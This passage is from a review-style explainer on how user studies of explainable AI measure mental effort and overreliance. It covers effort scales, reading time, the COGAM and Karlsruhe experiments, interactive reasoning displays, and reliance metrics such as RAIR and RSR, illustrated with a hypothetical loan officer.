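A quicker method is to ask people a single question about how much effort they used. The educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced the best-known version in 1992, with a nine-point scale from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort". Answering takes seconds, so researchers can ask the question after every decision and compare the effort people spent on right and wrong advice, which is difficult with a questionnaire at the end.

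The wording of the questions matters, though. The difficulty ratings that Cau and Spano used may not reflect effort, because an officer who finds a decision very hard may give up and follow the AI. Other studies use looser questions. Under cognitive load, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions about whether an AI system was overwhelming, its interface frustrating or a bar chart easy to interpret. A doctor could find a chart easy to interpret and still work hard to decide whether to believe it.

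Other questionnaires try to separate intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. For measuring cognitive load, Babaei and colleagues recommend two of these, one by Leppink and colleagues and one by Klepsch and colleagues, along with the Paas scale. In principle, questionnaires that separate the types of load could show whether an interactive explanation makes people struggle with the controls or think more about the decision, which a single effort rating cannot show.

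Questions that capture only one type of load are hard to write. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) measures extraneous load by asking how difficult it was to tell important from unimportant information in an explanation. For germane load, it asks how the explanation enhanced the person's understanding of why she received the decision. The second question measures how much people *think* they learned. Someone with an illusion of explanatory depth would give a high rating, so the study would record useful mental work that may not have happened.

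### Ratings after the task miss changes during it

People who fill in any of these questionnaires after a task have to rely on memory. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that distinguishes peak workload (the highest during a task), accumulated workload (the total over the task) and average workload (the total divided by the time).

If the officer's workload could be measured from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100, it might stay at 50 for the one minute she uses the static chart. With the what-if tool, it might be 90 for the first half minute, while she learns the controls, and then 30 for a minute and a half.

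| | Peak | Average | Accumulated (level × minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static chart | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| What-if tool | 90 | 45 | 90 |

The what-if tool is more demanding by two of these measures and less demanding by the third. Xie and Salvendy argue that all three influence the rating a person gives after the task, but nobody knows how much each one affects it. The best remedy also depends on which measure is the problem, since a tutorial could lower the peak, while fewer options might lower the total. Asking for ratings during the task would show how effort changes, but would also interrupt the thinking the researcher wants to measure.

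Ratings can also reflect how well people think the task went. Babaei and colleagues note that failure can make a task seem more demanding in hindsight. If researchers tell participants that they accepted bad advice and then ask about workload, the answers may partly measure disappointment.

### Completion time

Time is objective and easy to record, but it is an ambiguous measure of effort. If the officer spends three minutes with a chatbot and one minute with a chart, the chatbot's answers may have been harder to understand. She may also have found them interesting and asked more questions, or spent half the time waiting for replies. If she spends little time on an explanation, it may have settled the matter quickly, or she may have ignored it.

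Researchers can make time a less ambiguous measure of effort by recording the system's delays separately from the time the user spends reading, typing and editing. They still can't tell whether a user took longer because of interest or difficulty. Time measurements can also conflict with users' effort ratings, as they did in the Karlsruhe experiment described in the next section.

### Second tasks, eyes and brain activity

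Another method is to give people a second task to do at the same time, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. The more working memory the main task uses, the slower and less accurate they should be on the second one. This measures spare capacity without asking people to rate their own effort.

Measuring mental effort with a second task works only if the two tasks compete for the same mental resources. A driver can listen to directions more easily than she can read them, because driving already occupies her eyes. Similarly, a task with tones may not detect the load of a crowded visual dashboard. A more serious drawback for research on AI advice is that listening for tones leaves people less attention for checking the AI, so the measurement itself may lead them to accept more bad advice.

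Researchers can track mental effort from moment to moment through pupil size, eye movements and brain activity, without adding questions or extra work. Pupils widen when people think hard, but they also widen when a screen gets darker, and an interactive explanation keeps changing the screen. An eye tracker shows where someone looked and for how long, but a long look at the income slider could mean confusion or curiosity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, but it also picks up muscle movement, which is a problem when one group drags sliders and the other sits still and reads. These methods need equipment and controlled conditions, and only 6% of the 550 NASA-TLX studies in Hart's survey also took physiological measurements.

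Researchers can't check the questionnaires against other measures of workload, because studies repeatedly find that different measures do not rise and fall together, according to Babaei and colleagues. Matthews (2019) suggests that ratings may describe how people see themselves and be only loosely related to what their brains are doing. That would be a serious problem for a theory of working memory, but it would matter less for predicting whether the officer keeps using a tool, since her decision may depend on how tiring it feels. The effort-discounting method in the maze experiments measures something close to this by asking people what they would give up for an explanation.

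### Estimating load from the explanation itself

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to estimate how demanding an explanation would be before anyone used it. They based the estimate on the explanation's visual structure, with house price predictions as their example. They began with a generalized additive model (GAM), which draws a curve for each feature, such as the number of rooms, and adds up the values from all the curves to get a price. A page of curves can be accurate but tiring to read. A linear model reduces each feature to one number, which a bar can show, but it is less accurate. COGAM combines the two by keeping some curves, replacing others with bars, and leaving out the least useful features.

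To estimate load, Abdul and colleagues count *visual chunks*, the sections of a curve between changes of direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They then calibrated the count with 305 people, who each studied and memorised one of 27 versions of the explanation. This produced the equation

log *t* = 0.039*C* + 0.071*L* + 0.048*B* + other terms,

where *t* is the reading time, *C* is the number of chunks in curved graphs, *L* is the number of graphs with straight lines and *B* is the number of bars. If the logarithm is natural, each chunk adds about 4% to the reading time, each bar 5% and each straight-line graph 7%. A curve with three chunks therefore takes about as long to read as two or three bars, though it may say more about the AI.

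The evidence for counting chunks is weaker than the equation suggests. The full model explained only about a third of the variation in log reading time. It had separate terms for the number of curved graphs and the number of chunks, and the chunk term was negative, so for a given number of graphs, more chunks went with less reading time. The positive figure of 0.039 comes from assuming that graphs and chunks increase together, at about 3.4 chunks per graph, as they mostly did in the study materials. The results support the idea that more graphs take longer to read, but not that wigglier graphs do.

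In the main study, 398 people each saw bars only, a full set of curves or COGAM's mixture. They read the bars and the mixture faster than the full set of curves, and remembered them better. But their ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ measurably between the three. Abdul and colleagues suggest that everybody found the task demanding, which left little room for the ratings to differ, and that people could not compare explanations because each saw only one. The conclusion about load therefore depended on whether it was measured by reading time or by rating.

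Later work gives more support to the link between a curve's shape and the effort of reading it. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate 144 curves on the Paas scale. The number of "kinks" (peaks and troughs) explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings, and the number of chunks explained 85.7%. The two counts measure almost the same thing, so this is hardly a victory for kinks. The formula for the predicted rating is

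1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

A curve with four kinks gets 3.9 out of 9, one with six gets 4.4, and one with 50 gets 7.1. Each rating was an average over at least 12 people, so the formula predicts much less accurately how hard a particular person will find a curve. The curves also had no labels, and people didn't use them to make a decision.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Hudon, Demazure and colleagues (2021) examined how the way a system visualises its predictions affects users' cognitive load and confidence. In *Designing for Confidence* (Karran, Demazure and colleagues, 2022), the same team reported two studies that compared three kinds of visualisation, with shapes of differing clarity, and two orders of presenting the information. This research concerns how an explanation looks and when people see it, and does not isolate the effect of letting users control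 it.

COGAM's method would be hard to apply to an interactive explanation. It can score one screen, but the officer's what-if tool produces a new screen with every edit. Remembering and comparing ten screens is hard, even though each may be simple. *Incremental XAI* (2024) similarly criticises COGAM for optimising one explanation at a time and ignoring people's capacity to build up knowledge. Most later studies still measure load by asking users about it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, mostly lists NASA-TLX and other self-ratings, supplemented by reading time and memory tests.

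### More effort is not always worse

In the COGAM study, people who saw the full set of curves took the longest to read them but were the best at working out how much a change in one feature would change the predicted price. People who saw only bars were the worst at this. Judging the explanations by reading time alone would have made the bars look better than the curves.

The same applies to the loan officer. If she spends two minutes finding an error in the AI's advice, her higher effort rating reflects work that led to a better decision. Hart notes that workload and performance can diverge, since doing well on a difficult task may take a lot of work. She adds that boredom can make a seemingly easy task, such as watching for rare events, very tiring. Approving the advice of an AI that is nearly always right may be one of those tasks.

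Higher effort is a problem when it doesn't improve people's decisions or when they can't sustain it. To test for either problem, a study has to measure decision quality as well as effort, and preferably run long enough for the novelty of the controls to wear off.

### How often do studies measure load?

The 2024 survey of user experiments lists at least nine studies of AI-assisted decisions that measured cognitive load, workload or mental effort. The practice is therefore established, but these are only examples, and there is no reliable figure for the share of studies that measure load.

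A larger review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), sorted the measures from 121 user studies into six groups, none of which includes cognitive load. The closest measures are the time people spent on explanations, which appears four times, and how intrusive the explanations were, which appears twice. This may not mean that cognitive load is rarely measured. The review catalogued measures of the explanations themselves and largely left out their effects on users, so it could have missed studies that measured load as an effect.

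Studies that measure cognitive load have not settled whether explanations raise it in general. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) says that the effect varies with context and design, and cites a study that found no significant difference between people who saw an AI's explanations and people who saw only its output. Some experiments, like Cau and Spano's, record both load and what people did. Herm's *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (2023) measured cognitive load, task performance and task time in 271 prospective physicians.

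## Does control over explanations increase mental effort?

Interactive explanations usually take longer to use than static ones, but they don't always require more mental effort. In their review, Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI and seemed more useful to users, but took more time. The review's results on cognitive load were conflicting. One likely reason is that "interactive" covers both controls that create work, such as a panel of sliders, and controls that remove it, such as a button that shows the next step of an argument.

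### Longer use can mean more information

In the university admissions experiment mentioned earlier, Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different explanation interfaces online (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019). Those with an interactive interface understood the algorithm better, both by their own account and on a test, but took longer.

The extra time doesn't show that the interactive interface was harder to use, because someone who edits twenty applications sees twenty decisions, while someone with a static page sees only the ones the designer chose. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that many comparisons can't separate the effect of control from the effect of information, because the interactive version also gives people more information. They also describe an insurance study by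 Bove and colleagues, in which the interactive features only ranked and displayed the relevant factors. People were more satisfied with that interface but understood no more than people with a static one.

Time on a page can also vary for reasons that have little to do with thinking. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated how well they understood and how much they trusted visual explanations of AI systems, with and without added explanations by a language model. The added explanations raised the median time on a page only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. In a second sample of 63 people, the increase was between 80% and 158%, depending on the scenario. The researchers had decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of cognitive load, because it included the time spent entering ratings and people could switch to another browser tab.

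### The Karlsruhe experiment

Kölmel and colleagues tried to separate control from information. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, they gave 64 students of technical subjects ten rows of numbers to investigate. Each row had six values, labelled only A to F so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about loans or medicine. F was a yes-or-no outcome, which an AI predicted from the other five values. A, B and C determined F, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F. The students had 30 minutes to work out these relationships.

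When a student chose a row and pressed a button, the system produced ten counterfactuals, each an altered version of the row that would reverse the AI's prediction. It searched for the alterations with the lowest "loss", which is

loss = *P* + the sum, over all features, of *w* × (size of the change ÷ range of the feature).

*P* is 0 if the prediction changes and 100 if it doesn't, so the search strongly favours alterations that change the prediction. The weight *w* sets how heavily the search penalises changes to a feature. Suppose the prediction would reverse if A rose by 20 (its range is 100) or if C rose by 15 (its range is 50). With both weights at 1, the penalty is 0.2 for changing A and 0.3 for changing C, so the search prefers to change A. If the weight on A is 2, its penalty rises to 0.4, and the search prefers to change C. A loan officer could raise the weight on income to ask for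 counterfactuals that leave it unchanged where possible.

All participants could choose rows and request new counterfactuals as often as they liked. The groups differed in who set the weights. For one group, all weights stayed at 1. For another, the system chose new weights at random with every request and displayed them on locked sliders. The last group set the sliders themselves and could also exclude a feature so that it never changed.

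No group therefore had a fully static explanation. The experiment tested only control over how the system computes the explanation.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-controlled settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
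| Seconds per row | 64.7 | 114.1 | 51.8 |
| Rows chosen plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |

The ratings of mental demand and frustration use two NASA-TLX scales, which apparently run from 0 to 20. If so, people who controlled the settings rated mental demand about 23 points higher than people with fixed settings did, when converted to a 100-point scale.

About half of that increase appeared even when people had no control. People with random settings couldn't move the sliders, yet they rated mental demand 2.34 steps higher than people with fixed settings, a statistically significant difference. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a rationale behind the random settings by requesting one set after another and comparing them. The loan officer would have the same trouble if her system kept income fixed in one counterfactual and debts in the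 next without telling her why.

Kölmel and colleagues report no significant further rise in mental demand when people controlled the settings themselves. This doesn't show that control added nothing, because the rise from random to user-controlled settings was 2.18 steps, almost as large as the rise from fixed to random settings. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the rise from fixed to random settings had to be about 2.33 steps to count as significant, and it was just above that. The rise from random to user-controlled settings had to be about 2.36 steps and fell just short. The data fit two increases of similar size, both uncertain, at least as well as they fit one increase followed by a plateau.

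Frustration, by contrast, was significantly higher among people who controlled the settings than in either of the other groups. People with random settings were, if anything, less frustrated than people with fixed ones. The frustration therefore came from having to choose the settings rather than from the changes themselves.

### Were people frustrated by control or by these sliders?

Kölmel and colleagues think people were frustrated because they had to learn how the sliders worked while also trying to understand the AI. They also noticed that people who controlled the settings excluded features 33% of the time, compared with 14% under random settings. They interpret this as a way of making the task manageable, since each excluded feature leaves less to think about.

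The sliders may also be to blame. They ran from −5 to +5, and the paper describes them in two incompatible ways. In its description of the interface, a higher value made the system less likely to change a feature, but in its description of the algorithm, +5 gave the feature a weight close to zero, which would make the system more likely to change it. In both descriptions, −5 excluded the feature. If the description of the interface is right, moving a slider from 0 to −4 made a feature increasingly likely to change, and moving it one step further stopped it from changing at all. If the description of the algorithm is right and the students learned the other one, the sliders did the opposite of what they expected, except at −5.

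The interface also showed an error message if the settings were too restrictive for the search to succeed. A student who suspects that D and E don't matter would naturally test this by excluding A, B and C, to see whether changes to D and E alone can reverse the prediction. They should not be able to, so the search would probably fail and the student would see the error message. The failure would confirm the student's suspicion, but it looks like a mistake. People with random settings would rarely have had this experience, because the system excluded each feature with a probability of 15%, and so excluded A, B and C together in only about one request in 300. Kölmel and colleagues did not report how often the message appeared.

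The frustration result is convincing as a finding about this interface. It is weaker evidence that people find control over explanations frustrating in general.

### More exploration without more understanding

People who controlled the settings explored the most, but they understood the AI no better. Their average test score was 0.30 points lower than that of people with fixed settings, with an uncertainty range from roughly 1.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher. A large benefit from control is therefore unlikely in this task, though a small one is possible.

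Kölmel and colleagues point out that the task was simple, which may have left little for the controls to add. All three groups scored well, averaging around seven and a half out of ten, but they still had room to improve. If the test counted each of the five features as a yes-or-no judgement, guessing every answer would give a score of about four and a half, so the averages were only a little over halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

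Students with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, significantly above students who controlled the settings. Kölmel and colleagues see this as a possible illusion of explanatory depth, in which those who had seen the least felt they understood the most. This is the opposite of the worry that exploring an explanation makes people overconfident. The wording of the question may also explain the result. Students rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", which could refer to the AI that predicted F or to the system that generated the counterfactuals. Students with sliders had far more reason to notice that they didn't understand the system that generated the counterfactuals.

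People who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand but spent the least time on each row. People with random settings spent more than twice as long on each row and were the least frustrated. The time results would have been misleading on their own because every session lasted half an hour, so they only show how people divided that time among the rows.

### Did everyone get the same information?

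According to the abstract of the Karlsruhe paper, all three versions provided equivalent information. This informational parity should make it possible to attribute any differences to control. Elsewhere the paper claims parity only between the random and user-controlled versions, which is easier to defend.

Students with fixed settings requested about one set of counterfactuals each time they chose a row, which makes sense because searching again with the same row and weights would have tended to find similar alterations. The other groups requested several sets for each row or moved between rows more often. If the published averages describe a typical student, students saw about 31 sets in half an hour with fixed settings, about 72 with random settings, and about 76 when they controlled the settings. The sets were also more varied when the weights changed. The higher mental demand under random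 settings may therefore come from having more to read and compare.

The comparison between random and user-controlled settings comes closest to testing control, since people saw similar numbers of sets in both. But the contents of the sets differed, because people who controlled the settings excluded more features. The recorded-session experiment suggested earlier would pair each student who set the sliders with one who only saw the results, so both would get the same information.

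In this comparison, control clearly raised frustration, probably raised mental demand, and made no measurable difference to understanding. Kölmel and colleagues cite earlier work that associates high workload with overreliance, but their experiment could not test for overreliance because the students received no advice from the AI and had no decisions to make.

### Interactive displays of an AI's reasoning

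Other controls may save effort. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text is a static explanation and is often long. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would find errors more easily if they could step through the reasoning.

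In one study, 125 university students each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and an LLM had planted errors such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. Students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, say which step was wrong. Each student saw only one format. One group read ordinary text, while the others used an interactive display that showed the same steps as highlighted blocks of text, as lines of simplified computer code, or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities. Buttons on the display let students move forwards and backwards at their own pace.

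| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive groups did significantly better than the static text group on both measures of accuracy. But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group did. The percentage of correct judgements therefore mostly measures how often people caught wrong answers, and is weak evidence of whether they would accept right ones. Identifying the wrong step is a better test because rejecting every solution doesn't help with it. The diagram's advantage over static text was larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points.

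The evidence that the displays saved effort is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues used time as a stand-in for effort, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Times varied so much from person to person, with standard deviations of around 40 seconds, that a difference of five or seven seconds could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a significant overall difference in time, but it gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, identifying wrong steps and time. Three measures would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably misprints. The safest conclusion is that people found more errors without taking noticeably longer.

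It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from control. The interactive displays added a summary of the problem, kept the problem in view beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour, all of which a static page could do. Users could control only which step was on the screen, using buttons. To test whether the buttons helped, an experiment would need another group that saw the same diagram and colours with every step already visible.

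### Format can change load without any control

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why that missing comparison matters. In the experiment, 22 doctors diagnosed simulated patients with lung lesions, using advice from a conversational AI. The AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a table, highlighted text or a flowchart. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients in total, using all four formats with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the AI. The doctors could not adjust any of the explanations.

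Reported cognitive load was lowest with the decision tree (6.87), followed by the table (7.34), the highlighted text (7.92) and the flowchart (8.35). The tree's score was significantly lower than each of the others. Diagnoses took longest with the flowchart, averaging 106 seconds, compared with 88 to 93 seconds for the other formats. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but it was above 95% in all of them, which left little room for an explanation to improve it.

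According to Chu and colleagues, the formats reorganised the information without adding diagnostic evidence. If reorganising information can change load by itself, a study comparing plain text with an interactive diagram can't show that interaction caused the difference.

Doctors liked the highlighted text best and trusted it most, although it took more effort than the tree. Preference therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much mental effort a format takes. Several doctors who chose the highlighted text said they already knew the format from other chatbots.

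Doctors' load ratings were no higher when the AI was less reliable, but their diagnoses took longer. With the decision tree, they took 79 seconds per diagnosis when the AI was more reliable and 107 seconds when it was less reliable. With the table, they took 85 and 91 seconds. They may have spent the additional time checking doubtful advice. A designer who looked only at the ratings would choose the tree without noticing that it became much slower to use when the AI made more mistakes.

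### Asking instead of searching

A chat window could save effort by finding information for the user. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. It compared a dashboard, which had charts, filters and several views of the machines' data, with a chatbot that could look up the same data. Neither tool explained an AI's prediction, so the experiment is about the effort of getting information, which is only one part of using an explanation.

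Each manager used one of the two interfaces for three increasingly complex tasks. The easiest was to find the day a machine had used the least energy. The harder tasks required managers to find and combine more pieces of information. After each task, the managers filled in the NASA-TLX.

| Task | Extra workload with the dashboard (statistical model's units) | Accuracy, chat / dashboard | Seconds, chat / dashboard |
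|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.74 | 93% / 86% | 81 / 118 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 87% / 83% | 209 / 181 |
| Hard | 0.78 | 47% / 50% | 380 / 339 |

On the easy task, the managers with the chatbot reported a lower workload, finished 37 seconds sooner and were somewhat more accurate. On the medium task, the workload advantage shrank by almost half and the time advantage disappeared. On the hard task, the managers with the chatbot were slightly slower and less accurate on average, though both differences could be due to chance.

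In Figliè and colleagues' study, the chatbot's workload advantage over the dashboard shrank as the tasks got harder. On the hard task, the dashboard still produced 0.78 units more workload (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.26), even though people with the chatbot took no less time. These estimates don't support the paper's statement that the advantage disappeared.

They offer a plausible reason for the decline. A chatbot can quickly answer a question about one number, but its answers scroll out of view, so anyone comparing several numbers must remember them or scroll back. A dashboard can show them side by side. The loan officer would save effort by asking a chatbot how much the applicant owes, but that advantage might disappear if she asked for five counterfactuals and had to compare the first with the fifth.

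The order of the tasks could also explain this result. Everyone did the easy task first because the later ones built on it. A dashboard takes a while to learn, so the managers who used one may have caught up through practice rather than because the tasks became more complex. If so, the chatbot's advantage is mostly for beginners. Varying the order would have helped distinguish these explanations, but people who started with the later tasks would have found them confusing.

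Managers reported less workload with the chatbot, but they were no more willing to act on its information alone. They were more willing to rely on it than on the dashboard if they could first verify its information with another tool. These answers are what managers said they would do, so they do not measure overreliance.

Ratings may also make an AI assistant look less demanding than it is. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had AI help while reading computer code reacted more slowly, which the study treats as a sign of higher workload. They were still slower during a later quiz without the AI, and more experience with the programming language didn't prevent the slowdown. The experiment involved help with code, so it doesn't overturn the managers' ratings, but it suggests that a tool can feel easy because it removes the tedious part of a task, even though people still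 have to work to understand its answers.

### Controls that add work and controls that remove it

A control saves effort when it does what users would otherwise have to do in their heads or by searching. A button that shows one step at a time keeps their place in a long argument, and a chatbot finds a number that might be three screens away. The slider in the bird explanations helped similarly by hiding minor details.

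A control adds effort when users have to decide how to set it and then work out what it did. The Karlsruhe sliders and the menus for editing birds required both. What-if tools probably do too, but the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the effort can be worthwhile. People in that experiment took longer and understood more, whereas the Karlsruhe students worked harder and understood no more than before.

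*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four kinds of support in a tool for security analysts: the AI's confidence alone, an explanation in ordinary language, counterfactuals with sliders, and a hybrid. The counterfactuals produced the highest workload scores (NASA-TLX) and slowed people down, but they also improved accuracy. People were fastest with the explanations in ordinary language. The study attributes the delay partly to the time people spent inspecting sliders and partly to the density of the information. Because only the counterfactuals are described as having sliders, the results can't separate the effort of using the controls from the effort of reading a more complicated explanation. The hybrid produced significantly less load than the counterfactuals alone, which suggests that people can get some of the detail without all the added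 effort.

People may also find controls less tiring once they know them. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) compared a conventional flat screen with augmented reality, which displays explanations within the user's surroundings. People found augmented reality more engaging, and only three preferred the flat screen, but they also reported more workload with augmented reality. It had more features to operate, more information in view and unfamiliar ways of interacting. People who had worked with augmented reality before reported less workload than those who hadn't.

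That is a correlation, and people who find such interfaces easy may be the ones who seek out work with them. A better test would follow the same users over several weeks. The Karlsruhe students had half an hour with their sliders, and the typical manager finished the factory study in 26 minutes, so both experiments mostly measured the effort of using something new. A loan officer who uses the same what-if tool every day might soon find it no harder to use than a chart, or she might stop using it.

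## How is overreliance measured?

Researchers measure overreliance by giving people some wrong advice and counting how often they accept it. They need cases with known answers, so a study of loan officers might use old applications from people who have since repaid or defaulted. The same decisions can produce an overreliance rate of 30% or 83%, depending on the formula used.

### Deciding once or twice

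In a one-stage design, people see the case and the AI's advice together and decide once. Researchers can then calculate the share of wrong advice people accept, which was the measure in the maze experiments. But this design can't distinguish people misled by the AI from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

In a two-stage design, a participant such as a loan officer makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this method from research on how people use advice from other people. They think the first decision matters ethically as well as statistically, because it is worse for an AI's advice to lead someone to abandon a right answer than to fail to correct a wrong one.

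But asking for a first decision changes the task. When the advice arrives, the officer has already thought about the application and may not want to abandon her answer. Schemmer and colleagues accept that this may reduce overreliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that many real decisions include no independent first judgement. They reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that used both designs. People who decided first followed the AI less often, and their final answers were less accurate. A two-stage study may therefore report less overreliance than the same interface would cause in ordinary use.

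Researchers can estimate the first decision instead of collecting it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest building a model of human answers from people who judged the same cases without an AI. Such a model could be used to estimate how often people in general get an application wrong, but it would be less reliable for predicting what this particular officer would have decided without the AI.

### Twenty loan decisions

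Suppose the officer and the AI each either approve or refuse the same 20 applications in a two-stage study. The AI is right on 14 and wrong on 6. When the AI agrees with her first decision, she keeps it.

| | AI right (14 cases) | AI wrong (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed with the AI from the start | 8 | 2 |
| She disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 5 | 3 |
| She disagreed and kept her own answer | 1 | 1 |

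Her first decisions were right in 12 cases: the 8 in which she agreed with right advice and the 4 in which she disagreed with wrong advice. Her final decisions were right in 14. The usual measures, most of which appear as formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ all decisions | 12/20 = 60% at first, 14/20 = 70% at the end |
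| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 18/20 = 90% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| RAIR | switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the AI right | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| RSR | right answers kept ÷ cases where she was first right and the AI wrong | 1/4 = 0.25 |

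Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) and RSR (relative positive self-reliance). A perfect user would score 1 on both. RAIR equals the acceptance of wrong advice here only by coincidence, since RAIR counts user mistakes that the AI corrected and the other measure counts AI mistakes that the user accepted.

The agreement fraction of 90% makes the officer look very dependent on the AI, but in 10 of those 18 cases her answer already matched the AI's before she saw its advice. The switch fraction leaves these 10 cases out. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right, so neither can measure overreliance.

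Acceptance of wrong advice accounts for this, but it also includes two applications that the officer would have got wrong anyway. RSR covers only the four cases in which the AI contradicted her right answer, and she gave up that answer in three of them.

RSR is the better measure of whether the AI misled the officer. But it leaves out mistakes she shared with the AI, which a good explanation might have exposed. It also can't detect whether a what-if tool made her surer of such a mistake. For an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses, it makes no difference whether the officer or the AI made the mistake first.

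### People can become more accurate and still overrely

The officer accepted five of the six wrong recommendations, but her accuracy still rose by ten percentage points because she corrected five mistakes and changed only three right answers to wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would make the interface look successful.

Her 70% is also exactly what she would have scored by accepting all the advice without reading a single application. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for doing better than the AI alone, provided that people don't change answers on which they and the AI agree:

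RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*.

*IA* is the number of cases where the person is initially right and the AI is wrong, and *CA* is the number where the person is initially wrong and the AI is right. The left side is the number of AI errors the person stops, and the right side is the number of times she rejects good advice. For the officer, both sides equal 1, so her judgement added nothing overall.

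Accuracy can even rise when people have no idea which advice is right. Suppose they follow a share *A* of the AI's recommendations at random and do the opposite on the rest. If the AI is right with probability *p*, Schoeffer and colleagues show that their expected accuracy in a yes-or-no task is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow half of its advice will be right 50% of the time. If a new explanation leads them to follow 90% of its advice, their accuracy will rise to 66%, even though they are no better at spotting its errors.

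*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people who saw explanations rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% for people who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore came from accepting more of the right advice. The paper warns against taking it as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

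### Why a higher RAIR may not mean better judgement

RAIR has the same weakness if a study reports it alone. Suppose a user switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. Then her RAIR is *s*, because she accepts that share of the right advice. Her RSR is 1 − *s*, because she keeps her own answer in the remaining cases. Therefore

RAIR + RSR = *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1.

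An interface that raises her switching rate from 50% to 80% will raise her RAIR from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower her RSR from 0.5 to 0.2, because it has made her easier to persuade without improving her judgement.

The sum exceeds 1 only if people switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The officer switched in 83% of disagreements when the AI was right and 75% when it was wrong, so her sum is 1.08. If she had accepted right advice in one fewer case, four instead of five, the sum would have fallen below 1, to 0.92.

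In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanations. Together, these results suggest that examples mainly made the advice more persuasive. The RAIR result alone would have suggested that examples help people use AI well.

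The sum also changes how to interpret the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. They asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and excluded one person from the analysis. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For half the participants, the system also highlighted the words that, according to LIME, had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
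|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| RAIR + RSR | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People in the group without explanations rejected 72% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer, but they also rejected 70% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong one. They mostly stuck to their first answer. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the group's high RSR as a sign that they could.

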